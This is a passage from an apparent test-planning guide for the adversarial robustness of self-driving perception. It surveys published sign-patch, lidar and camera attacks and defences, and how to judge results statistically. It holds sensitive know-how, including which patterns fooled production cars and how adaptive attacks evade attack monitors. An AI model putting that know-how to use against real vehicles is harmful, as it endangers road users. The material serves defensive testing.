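The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, the attack with the highest published rate, never worked, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

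The average makes the cars look safer than the separate results do. Both successful patterns worked against the same car's stop-sign function, and each worked on all three runs. An attacker who tried the six stop-sign patterns on that car would find two reliable ones. Under a rule that counts the strongest attack, the car's stop-sign function fails, even though its speed-limit function withstood every attack.

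The 28 failures are weaker evidence than the two successes. A pattern that works on one drive in three would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The low speed also gave the cars far more frames in which to recognize the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with two seconds at 35 mph, so a pattern that failed on the roof might work at road speed.

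### Cars that remember signs

A single detection can be enough to make a car react to a sign, because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars reacted in every run as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically discards an object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position.

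To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to succeed during the whole approach. To make it report a sign that does not exist, the attack has to succeed only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into m windows, each as long as the car needs to store a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's per-frame success rate in window j, then

success of a hiding attack = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

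success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

With five windows, a hiding attack that succeeds in 90% of frames works on 59% of approaches, while an appearing attack that succeeds in 10% of frames works on 41%.

The formula changes the assessment of published attacks. In white-box tests with printed signs, RP2 hid the stop sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 57%, but the formula gives 6.6% for the whole approach. A tester who wants a strong hiding attack should therefore give the weakest distance band extra weight in the EOT average.

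The multiplication treats the windows as independent, but misses under attack can cluster, as they do for pedestrians, so the true rate for a hiding attack could be higher. Memory also cannot explain all of the attacks' failures on the cars, and Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute those failures to it only in part. The one car without this memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that did store signs was defeated by two.

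A supplier can count sign memory as protection against hiding attacks if the tested system includes it. The supplier must then also test appearing attacks, because memory makes them easier. The argument for counting memory as protection does not apply to pedestrians, because they move away from where the car detected them.

### DiffSign and its ten drives

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DiffSign, an appearing attack. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like graffiti or advertisements to people but that a detector recognizes as traffic signs. The team drove two production cars past the printed pictures, placed in front of the car or to the side, ten times per scenario. An observer in the back seat noted whether the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a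 "children crossing" sign. The cars did so on 97% of the drives overall.

This result is consistent with the 6.67%. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide signs and Ma and colleagues tried to create them, and memory makes hiding harder and creating easier. For the SIB attack, the memory formula gives a transfer success rate of 12% for the hiding version and 64% for the appearing version. The patterns also differed in quality. In a digital comparison on eight detectors, DiffSign averaged 83% and SIB's appearing version 17%. The cars and signs also differed, and neither study ran both kinds of attack on the same cars, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

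Ten drives can show that an attack works repeatedly under one set of conditions, which already matters to the manufacturer, but they cannot establish the success rate precisely. A pattern that works on only three drives in four would still succeed on all ten in about one series in 18, so confidence intervals should be calculated with the verdict. Ten drives on one sunny afternoon also share the same light, printed pattern and car, so they reveal little about rain, night or other car models. Ma and colleagues list their use of only two cars and two sign types as limitations.

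The 97% figure counts signs on a display, and the team did not measure whether the cars braked. Their account of the drives also mentions no control picture. Reporting a speed limit for any red ring with a drawing inside is a different fault from weakness against an optimized pattern. To tell the two faults apart, the tester needs an ordinary picture with the same size, shape and colours.

### How test conditions limit a claim

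Ji and colleagues describe their attack as robust at varying distances and angles "in real-world settings". For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15 degrees. They cropped the photographs to the sign and ran four classifiers on them. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of images against the model they had made the patterns for, and on 43% to 52% against the other three. All four models classified the clean prints correctly, so the errors came from the patterns.

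A sign as wide as an A4 sheet (21 cm) looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 60 cm sign does at about 4.3 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.3 seconds. The success rate already fell as the distance grew from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to the small prints. The phone's pictures were 3,072 pixels wide, far sharper than the detector input of many driving systems, and they were cropped, so the model did not have to find the sign. The team also printed patterns that had transferred especially well in the digital tests, so 78.3% is not the success rate of an average pattern.

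The test supports the narrow claim that, in daylight, printed patterns selected for strong digital results fool a sign classifier in 78% of cropped phone photographs taken from at most 1.5 metres. This is useful evidence that the patterns still work after printing. A supplier whose model resists the patterns in the same test could make only an equally narrow claim, because its detector might still fail at 20 metres.

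### A test matrix for patches and altered signs

The matrix below suits a sign reader for city streets. Its values are examples.

| Factor | Values | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Clean sign, sign with a plain grey patch, attacked sign | Photograph and measured colours of each print |
| Distance | From 50 metres until the car has passed | Recall in bands of 5 metres |
| Side position | 2 and 5 metres from the car's path | Viewing angle in each frame |
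| Speed | 10, 30 and 50 km/h | Actual speed and frame rate |
| Light | Direct sun, overcast, night with headlamps | Light level at the sign, in lux |
| Repeats | 10 drives per combination | Every drive, including aborted ones |

The clean sign shows whether the system works at all under these conditions. The grey patch is the same size as the attack and serves as a control, as in the budget sweep. For an appearing attack, an ordinary picture replaces the grey patch, and a bare post shows whether the car reports signs that aren't there.

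Distance and angle change together during a drive. A sign 3 metres to the side is about 6 degrees off the car's axis at 30 metres and 31 degrees at 5 metres. If recall drops close to the sign, the tester needs a few photographs from a stationary car to find out whether distance or angle caused the drop.

The tester also cannot assume that a condition that weakens one pattern will weaken another. The per-frame success rate of DiffSign's stop-sign picture fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night, but that of its speed-limit picture stayed at 97%. The effect of distance depended on the detector. The stop-sign picture fooled YOLOv4 in every frame within 10 metres but in 17% of frames beyond 25 metres, while it fooled Faster R-CNN at every distance.

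The full matrix has 54 combinations of object, position, speed and light, which makes 540 drives at ten drives each. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes per run, so 540 drives would take around 27 hours. They decided against 30 runs per pattern because the light would have changed too much over the day. Testers can reduce this problem by alternating clean, grey and attacked signs, so that changes in light affect all three. They can also screen patterns from a stationary car and run driving tests only on the strongest.

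If a driver aborts a run and reverses to the start, the car may still have the sign in memory and display it on the next run. Ma and colleagues therefore moved the car away after each trial and made sure its memory was clear.

Testers try clothing patches on a movable dummy and add its posture and the folds in the fabric to the test matrix. The pass/fail result depends on whether the tracker confirms the dummy before the last useful point, as in the threshold for approaches.

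### LiDAR and camera interference

Interference with a sensor calls for a smaller matrix, because the testers can do most of the work on recorded data.

| Interference | What varies | Control | What the testers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lidar points | Points per scan, position, duration | Equipment in place but switched off | Confirmed false tracks, braking, time at a standstill |
| Missing lidar points | Share of the object's points, distance, duration | Equipment in place but switched off | Approaches without a track in time |
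| Light aimed at the camera | Light level at the lens, direction, daylight or night | Lamp in place but switched off | Recall, lost tracks, time to recover |
| Film on the lens | Share and position of the covered area | Clear film | Recall in each part of the image |

The testers first measure on a bench how much the assumed attacker's equipment can change the sensor's output. This measurement sets the attack budget, the limit within which they edit recorded scans or images. The edits must also match the physics of the sensor. For example, if a lidar reports one return per beam, a false point added in front of a wall must replace the wall's point in that direction. The testers then repeat a few cases on the real sensor to confirm that the edited recordings resemble actual interference. People near the test need protection from the light source.

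Time at a standstill matters because some attackers want to block traffic. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that simulate a fixed obstacle and keep the vehicle stuck in front of it. The stuck vehicle would pass a test that counts only collisions.

The plan must also define how to count a detected fault. If a dazzled camera reports that it is blind and the car slows down safely, the detector fails on recall because it missed every pedestrian, but the vehicle passes because it reacted correctly. The report should give both results.

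### Objects in front of several cameras

Pasting an attack into one image does not properly test detectors such as BEVFormer, which merge several camera views, because a real object would also appear in neighbouring cameras and later frames, with its angle matching each view.

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) inserted a patterned cylinder about 2 metres high into recorded street scenes from nuScenes. They placed it 10 cm from a vehicle and rendered it correctly for all six cameras. As a control, they put a plain grey cylinder in the same place. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

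| Detector | No object | Grey cylinder | Attack object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

For BEVDet, the grey cylinder alone accounts for more than a fifth of the total drop. How the attack object is rendered also affects the score. When Li, Xiang and colleagues ignored vehicles in front of the object, BEVDet's score fell to 0.130, which overstates the attack's effect.

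They also built a physical version and placed it beside a real car. In their example images, the detector shifts the car's box or reports a second car, while the grey cylinder causes neither error. They present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate. All three detectors used only cameras. A lidar would also measure the cylinder as a solid object, so a system that fuses lidar and camera data needs a test in which the object appears in both the scan and the images.

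### Frames, tracks and vehicle reactions

*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a simulation platform for such tests, found that 20 of 23 studies of attacks on camera detection had measured only the effect on the detection component. In a competition on the platform, teams designed patches to make a simulated car drive into a truck. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time, but the tracker kept track of the truck and the car did not crash. The paper also cites an estimate that even a 98% success rate may not be enough.

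This follows from the tracker settings given at the start. If misses were independent from frame to frame, an attack that succeeds on 60% of frames would have only about a 5% chance of suppressing a given run of six frames, which is enough to delete a track in Apollo. An attack that succeeds on 98% of frames would have about a 45% chance of suppressing the 40 frames in a row that the research tracker tolerates.

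| Measure | Suitable for | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | Finding weak distances, comparing patterns or builds | Detector output for every frame |
| Per track | The verdict on a perception component | Whole approaches and the vehicle's own tracker |
| Per vehicle reaction | Claims about stopping, braking or displayed signs | The complete vehicle or a simulation of it |

A supplier can log all three in one drive. An outside tester with a production car usually sees only the reaction, sometimes after a delay. The cars in the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues displayed a new speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign, so testers could not tell from the display when the detector had recognized the sign.

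Per-frame results can also rank attacks wrongly if testers ignore distance. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten trials but never stopped for the false signs from three earlier attacks. The researchers explain that the detector recognized the earlier patterns too late for the car to react. Shen and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that component-level and vehicle-level results often contradicted each other.

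### Simulation, test track and road

Simulation suits tests that involve collisions, high speeds or many repeats. It is also far cheaper than physical testing. Hu and colleagues put the price of a complete autonomous test vehicle at about $250,000. But simulation is less realistic, because a rendered sticker has not been printed, lit by real sunlight or captured through the car's own lens.

Testers get those missing parts from the test track, where they measure detection by distance, angle and light and feed the results into the simulation. They then run some of the same approaches on the track and in the simulation. If the tracker confirms the dummy on nine of ten approaches on the track but five of ten in the simulation, the team has to find the cause of the difference before it relies on simulated results for speeds it cannot drive safely. The track has to be closed to others, and the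 patterns must be out of sight of public roads, as they were on the car-park roof.

Road trials should contain no attacks, because an altered sign could mislead other drivers and their cars. They measure clean recall and false tracks over many hours of ordinary driving, including driving past graffiti and with dirty lenses. Their recordings also provide new scenes for digital attacks and simulation.

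## Testing a defence: robustness gained, clean performance lost and time added

A supplier whose detector fails under attack will usually add a defence and test again. The defence may raise recall under attack but still make the car less safe, if it causes the detector to miss more pedestrians when there is no attack or to report them too late for the car to brake. The repeat test therefore has to measure recall both with and without an attack, as well as the time the defence adds to each detection.

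### One comparison, three gates

The tester runs the undefended and defended builds on the same images, with the same attack budget and operating point, so that gains from a lower confidence threshold are not mistaken for gains from the defence.

Testers have to generate the attack again for each build, because attacked images saved from the undefended build only show whether an old attack still works on the new build.

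| Gate | Example limit | How the tester measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack | The plan's threshold, in every distance band | Attack designed against the defended build |
| Clean performance | Recall at most 1 percentage point lower; false alarms within the plan's cap | Both builds on the same unattacked pedestrians |
| Overhead | At most 100 ms per frame, attacked or not | Longest time on the vehicle's own computer |

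The defended build has to pass all three, and a large gain at one gate cannot pay for a failure at another.

If the defence involves retraining, the undefended build used for comparison needs the same extra data. In *ARMOR*, a defence for detecting cars from above, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 780 images from a fixed camera over a side street. Its average confidence in cars with a transferred patch on the roof was 0.18. Adding copies of the images with artificial snow, rain and fog to the training data doubled this to 0.36 without any defence. A supplier who compared a defended build trained on the weather images with the 0.18 would credit the defence with the effect of those images.

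### What each kind of defence changes

| Defence | What it changes | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's weights | Longer training, lower clean performance, no added run time |
| Input cleaning | The image before it reaches the model | Time on every frame, lost detail |
| Attack detection | Adds a monitor that raises an alarm | A second model or check, false alarms |
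| Certified defence | Runs the model on many altered copies of the image and combines the results | Run time many times higher |

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set. In its standard form it searches for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which lowers the loss on those attacked images. The model learns to resist the attacks used in training, but sometimes few others. When Chen and colleagues trained their stop-sign detector on images with RP2 stickers, its mAP under FGSM fell from 73% to 41%. They also retrained the model that estimates the distance to the car ahead, using a mixture of four attacks. Its average error under Auto-PGD for cars within 20 metres dropped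 from 34 metres to 6. But in images with only random noise, it placed cars 60 to 80 metres away an average of 43 metres too close, compared with an error of 0.14 metres before retraining.

Input cleaning tries to remove the attack from the image. In the same study, a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, raised stop-sign recall under FGSM from 61% to 75%. Image filters of this kind took about 20 ms per frame. Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, raised recall to 94% but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

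### AdROD and its rivals

AdROD, the defence by Wu and colleagues, randomises both the detector and its input. For each frame, a small generator network uses random numbers to change the detector's weights, producing up to ten new versions of the detector. The same random numbers determine how the image's pixels are shuffled within 4 by 4 blocks for each version, which has learned to process images shuffled that way. A patch that fools one version is less likely to fool the others. Training uses only clean images.

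AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten versions on every frame. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, and starts the other versions when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

The table compares AdROD-I with other defences. Recall is low throughout, partly because the clean results come from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with many object classes. The attacks are digital patches optimized on the undefended detector, and success is the share of frames in which they work.

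| Defence | Clean recall | Clean mAP | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, cars | Run time (undefended = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 0.562 | 72.8% | 91.3% | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 50.3% | 0.539 | 19.0% | 61.4% | 1 |
| LGS (smooths areas of sharp contrast) | 43.6% | 0.472 | 52.1% | 64.8% | 1.1 |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 51.3% | 0.558 | 72.8% | 64.4% | 5.6 |
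| JPEG compression | 49.2% | 0.537 | 75.1% | 89.5% | 6.7 |
| AdROD-I | 50.8% | 0.541 | 19.5% | 24.7% | 13.1 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 52.0% | 0.557 | 65.1% | 91.3% | 96.6 |

Adversarial training does as well as AdROD-I on stop signs and adds no run time, so it would look like the best choice if only stop signs were tested. On cars, which were not attacked during its training, the patch still succeeds in 61% of frames. SAC did not protect stop signs, but it cut the success rate of a square patch on people from 59% to 12%. A plan therefore has to test a defence on every class it is claimed to protect, with patches of several shapes.

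Wu and colleagues also attached a printed patch to a real stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. The attack's average success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

The defence was less effective in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where the car drove at 20 km/h and a wide-angle camera made the sign smaller in the image. Of two patches, the one optimized at the higher resolution succeeded in 76% of frames without a defence, 31% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. Both versions still more than halved the success rate, but a supplier who quoted only the 2.5% would be reporting a result for a single patch, camera and road.

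### When a large gain is not enough

RobustDet is a detector with a built-in network that estimates whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt it for Faster R-CNN and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, using images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset.

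| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| With RobustDet | 19.8 | 6.2 |

The defended detector would fail any sensible recall threshold, even though the defence raises performance under attack 34-fold. Under attack, the defended model keeps 31% of its clean score, compared with less than 1% for the standard model, but the resulting score of 6.2 is only about a fifth of what the standard model scores on clean images. The defence also lowers the clean score by a third, and that loss applies on every drive. For small objects, which on a road are often the distant ones, the defended model scored 8.1 on clean images and 2.4 under attack.

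The comparison is weak evidence about RobustDet itself. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit were promoting a rival defence, and they acknowledge that better training settings might improve the clean score. The attack budget was also twice the usual one.

The loss of clean performance also depends on the data. LipSSD loses only three points of mAP on KITTI's street scenes. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes to KITTI's three, Lébé and colleagues measured a drop from 78.7 to 56.6, while an adversarially trained SSD scored 64.1. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but adds nothing to the run time. A supplier with a simple detection task might reasonably choose it, but would still have to measure the loss on its own recordings.

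### Does the attacker know about the defence?

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also built an attack detector, and they report that it identified all the attacked images, "100%", in a comparison with RobustDet. (Their results table gives 99.9%.) It runs two models on each frame, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines them pixel by pixel. The monitor counts the objects on which the two agree in both place and class. The consistency score is

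C = 2 · (objects both models agree on) / (objects found by the first + objects found by the second)

If the box model finds ten objects, the outline model finds eight, and six match, C is 12/18, or 0.67. When C falls below a set limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

An assessor should first ask whether the attacker knew about the monitor. In the test behind the 100%, the attacker had the weights of the box model and attacked only that model. The result therefore shows that the monitor catches practically every image altered by an attacker who does not know about the second model. That has some value against someone who prints a published pattern, but a plan that assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the defences, needs more evidence.

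The next test used an adaptive attack, designed to blind both models and make their remaining errors agree. A weight β in the attack's loss function sets how much agreement counts. Clean images scored 0.91 on average in this test.

| Attack | mAP, box model | mAP, outline model | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Box model only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
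| Both models, with matching errors | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Both models fail almost completely in the last row, but their outputs agree far more than under the simple attack. The detector's AUC falls to 0.95, from 0.999 for the best pairs of models under the simple attack. An AUC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen attacked one 95% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the adaptive attack seems to have used a different pair of models. The AUC was also still falling as β rose, and the researchers see room for a better loss function, so 0.95 is not a worst case.

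The monitor worked better against larger changes, because they made the models disagree more. But an attacker who may change 16 levels can choose to change only 8, which was enough to cut the mAP of one box model from 30.2 to 4.2. The tester therefore has to try a range of budgets and count, at each one, the attacks that both hide the object and don't trigger the alarm.

Calling an attack "defence-aware" does not show that it tested a defence fully either. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested ARMOR and several other defences against transferred and defence-aware patches. For the other defences, average confidence in the attacked cars fell from between 0.31 and 0.48 under the transferred patch to between 0.14 and 0.30 under the defence-aware one. For ARMOR, it fell from 0.73 to 0.62. But for three of the other defences, the "defence-aware" patch was made for the underlying fine-tuned detector without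 the defence in place, so a fully adaptive attack might have lowered confidence further. ARMOR's figure dropped to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, when the search for a patch started from a random pattern instead of the old patch.

In AdROD's adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole design but not the random numbers drawn for each frame. Withholding these numbers is fair as long as nobody can predict them, since they work like a key that changes with every frame. The attacker averaged the loss over several sampled versions of the detector. Using two versions raised the attack's success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%, but using ten gave only 15.3%.

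Wu and colleagues explain that one patch is harder to optimize against more versions. This is plausible, but it describes a difficulty in the search. An attacker who knows more can always reuse the old patch and get 19.5%, so any lower figure means that the search failed to find a patch at least as good. An assessor should ask for more optimization steps and restarts before accepting 25.7% as the worst case.

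These attacks also used still images, which cannot test AdROD-II's tracker. AdROD-II starts its extra versions only after it loses an object it was already tracking, so a sign that stays hidden from the moment it comes into view never triggers them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An adaptive test of AdROD-II should include attacks that hide a sign in this way.

The plan should generally list every part of the defence, and the tester should record how the attack tries to get past each one, so that a missing entry shows that a part has not been tested. For a monitor, the attack's loss needs a term that penalises setting off the alarm. For input cleaning, the attack has to run through the cleaning step.

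### False alarms and what the car does next

The 99.9% detection rate is reported without a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would detect 100% of attacks. The false-alarm rate can't be worked out from the AUC, which averages over all possible alarm thresholds, while the car uses only one. The following figures assume that the scores of clean and attacked images have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, which real scores will match only roughly.

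| AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |

At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 false alarms an hour, and 0.1% means 36. Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames would remove most of these if they were independent, but a confusing scene can easily set off an alarm in every frame. The plan should therefore set a limit on alarm episodes per hour of ordinary driving before the test, and measure the detection rate at that limit.

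An alarm also does not locate the pedestrian. Suppose testers attack the detector on 1,000 pedestrians. It still finds 300, and the monitor raises an alarm for 630 of the 700 it misses. Recall under attack is 30%. The supplier may want to add the 63% that raised an alarm and report that the system handled 93%, but those cases count only if the car does something useful after the alarm.

In the road trial by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, a printed stop sign fooled the box model at 25 and 20 metres. The monitor detected the attack, but the software only logged the alarm, so a car that took no further action would have driven on. Because detecting an attack does not correct the output, RobustDet's 19% and the monitor's 99.9% are not directly comparable. The 19% is the share of attacked images in which RobustDet's output still matched the real objects well enough, while the 99.9% is the share of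 images in which the monitor detected that something was wrong.

The plan has to specify how the car reacts to the monitor's alarm and test that reaction. The car might rely on lidar and radar for a while, slow down, or hand over to the driver. Each takes time, so an alarm helps only if it comes early enough for the reaction to finish before the car reaches the pedestrian. If the car reacts by braking, an attacker could stop every passing car with a poster that reliably sets off the alarm, so the plan also needs to include an attack that tries to cause alarms.

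It can be hard to choose how a car should react to a defence's warning, as with AdROD-II. When the extra versions fail for some time to recover a lost object, the software issues a warning and then switches them off. The warning may mean that an attack has succeeded or that there was never an object there. The car should brake only in the first case, but the warning alone doesn't show which case it is.

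### Certified recall

A certified defence comes with a proof that it works for particular objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks and runs an ordinary detector on each masked copy. If one mask covers the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence that copy, whatever the patch's pattern. *ObjectSeeker* then checks, for each object, whether the system is guaranteed to detect it under any white-box adaptive attack within the stated limits.

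Certified recall is the share of all real objects that pass such a check. For the same threat model and the same definition of a detection,

certified recall ≤ worst-case recall ≤ recall measured under attack

Recall measured under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case recall, because a better attack could lower it, while certified recall is a lower bound that holds against every permitted attack. If certified recall is 30% and recall under the strongest attack tried is 84%, the true worst case lies between the two. The tester should also run attacks on a certified defence, because measured recall below the certified figure would reveal an error in the software or the proof.

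Certified figures tend to be low. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which claims to be the first defence with a non-trivial guarantee against patches that hide objects, describes its certified values as "still limited". An object counts as certified only if no patch at any permitted position can hide it, including one directly over a person's face. For dogs, one of the better classes, certified recall was about 60% with patches close to the object. The paper reports certified recall at a clean recall of 80% or 60%. An assessor needs both the certified and the clean figure. Certified recall can never exceed clean recall, since the attacker may choose to change nothing.

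A certified defence's guarantee holds only for the attacks in its threat model. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers a single patch, and Wang, Lau and colleagues note that several patches or a large one break it. Randomized smoothing averages over noisy copies of the image to give guarantees for small changes to the whole image, but they describe it as impractical because it needs thousands of model runs per frame. Even within the threat model, a guarantee may cover few of the objects that matter. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the patch's success rate on cars was the same with ObjectSeeker as with no defence. They observe that ObjectSeeker is less effective when the patch overlaps the object, presumably because a mask over the patch then hides much of the car too.

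A supplier that claims certified recall should therefore state the number, size and position of the patches, the clean recall, and what counts as a detection. The assessor should also ask whether an alarm without a bounding box counts as one.

### Showing that clean recall has not fallen by a point

Suppliers often write that a defence causes "no significant loss" of clean recall. A small test will nearly always support this claim, because it cannot detect a loss of a few percentage points. Suppose that in a test with 200 pedestrians, only the undefended build detects four of them and only the defended build detects another two. The defended build's recall is then one percentage point lower. That difference could easily be chance, but the true loss could also be as high as three points.

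A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the defence costs at least one percentage point of recall, and the supplier passes only if the data rule that out. Both builds see the same n pedestrians. Let b be the number that only the undefended build finds, and c the number that only the defended build finds. Then

loss d = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

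upper limit = d + 1.645 × standard error

The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit, and the defence passes if that limit is below one percentage point. In an invented test with 3,000 pedestrians, the undefended build finds 2,940 (98%) and the defended build finds 2,925 (97.5%).

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by the undefended build | 45 | 75 |
| Found only by the defended build | 30 | 60 |
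| Loss of recall | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Standard error | 0.29 points | 0.39 points |
| Upper limit | 0.97 points | 1.14 points |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The two recalls are the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because the builds give different results for more people in case 2, which makes the difference in recall less certain. The report therefore needs b and c as well as the two percentages. AdROD-I's clean recall was 0.7 points below the undefended detector's, which is within the margin, but Wu and colleagues do not give the paired counts, so it is unclear whether AdROD-I would pass.

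The formula assumes that the pedestrians are independent, so twenty frames of one person must not count as twenty people. A defence that blurs the image could make the detector miss mostly distant people, so the tester should also report the loss for each distance band.

With a clean recall of 98%, a margin of one percentage point allows misses to rise from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. The margin needs a reason, just as the recall threshold does. The baseline for it also has to be a fixed build. If each new version may lose a point against the previous one, five updates can take recall from 98% to 93% without a failed test.

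### Timing the defence while it is under attack

At ten frames a second, the rate that SMIRK requires, a new image arrives every 100 ms. If the perception component takes longer than that to process an image, images queue up or the software drops some of them. An average processing time below 100 ms isn't enough, because the frames that take longer may be the ones that show a pedestrian.

AdROD-II shows why the tester has to measure a defence's run time under attack. Before it detects an attack, AdROD-II takes 1.03 times as long as the undefended detector and processes 68.7 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Once the defence was active in the outdoor trial, it averaged 5.08 times the undefended run time, or 13.9 frames a second. Wu and colleagues note that this average meets a 100 ms deadline.

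They also give a formula for the run time, which is (1.21k + 1.03) times the undefended run time, where k is the number of extra versions the software runs. At these frame rates, one undefended pass takes about 14 ms, which gives the following times.

| Extra versions run | Run time (undefended = 1) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 15 ms |
| 3 | 4.66 | 66 ms |
| 5 | 7.08 | 100 ms |
| 10 | 13.13 | 186 ms |

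The software stops once it has recovered every lost object. If it cannot recover one of them, it runs all ten versions, so it is slowest when the attack is working. At 186 ms per frame and 50 km/h, the car moves 2.6 metres between results. It travels more than 10 metres during the four detections that Apollo's tracker needs, compared with less than 6 metres at 100 ms per frame.

The supplier could cap k at four and stay within the limit. It would then have to measure recall under attack again with that cap, because the published success rates were measured with up to ten versions allowed. The reported recall and run time have to come from the same settings.

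How much a delay matters depends on the task. In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues lowered the rate at which the car received new detections. At 20 to 30 km/h, neither mode of AdROD missed more than a few stops in front of an attacked stop sign, even at five detections a second. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II missed more stops at five to ten detections a second, while AdROD-I still missed none. A stop sign is in view for the whole approach, so these results may not apply to hazards that appear suddenly, such as a child running out from behind a van.

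An attacker may also try to increase run time. Lébé and colleagues list longer inference as a possible effect of attacks on detectors. An attack that fills the image with false candidates gives non-maximum suppression more to process, and one that makes tracked objects flicker could keep AdROD-II's extra versions running.

The tester should measure the time from when the camera image arrives to when the list of objects is finished, on the vehicle's own computer, with the other driving functions running. The recordings should include crowded streets and attacked sequences, with at least one attack designed to slow the system down. The report gives the longest time and the number of frames that exceeded the time limit. Since the longest time observed may not be the longest possible, the tester should also force the software through its slowest path, for example by making AdROD-II run all ten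 versions.

The test plan should also limit memory, because the defence shares the computer with other functions. The RobustDet model took up 643 MB, compared with 350 MB for the consistency monitor's two models together. To calculate energy, the tester multiplies power by time. If the computer draws a constant 30 watts, a frame that takes 15 ms uses about 0.45 joules and one that takes 186 ms uses about 5.6. Sustained load also heats the computer, which may then slow down, so the test run under attack should last until the temperature stops rising.

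## From measurements to a verdict: sample size, mixed results and retesting

A test measures recall on a sample of pedestrians, while the threshold applies to every pedestrian the car will meet. If a detector under attack finds 460 of 500 pedestrians, its measured recall is 92%, but another 500 from the same streets might give 90% or 94%. The team therefore compares the threshold with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true recall is unlikely to be below.

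A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound exceeds the true recall in at most 5% of tests. A detector whose true recall is just under the threshold therefore passes at most 5% of the time if the team compares this bound with the threshold, but about half the time if it compares the measured recall.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, build this comparison into a general procedure for AI products. The team first agrees a lower limit, for example 95% recall, then estimates a confidence interval, and finally calculates

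capability index = (measured recall − limit) / (measured recall − lower bound)

An index below 1 means the lower bound is below the limit, so the product fails. Albertini and colleagues call an index above 2 "excellent", but a mediocre detector can score that high if the sample is large enough. With more than 50,000 independent pedestrians, a measured recall of 90.5% would score 2 against a limit of 90%. The lower bound is easier to interpret than the index.

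The bound covers only chance in the choice of pedestrians. It does not allow for a weak attack.

### 460 detections in 500

Suppose the plan requires 90% and the detector finds 460 of 500 pedestrians. For now, assume that the detections are independent. With p as the measured recall, n as the number of pedestrians and z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound, the two common formulas are

simple normal bound = p − z · √( p(1 − p) / n )

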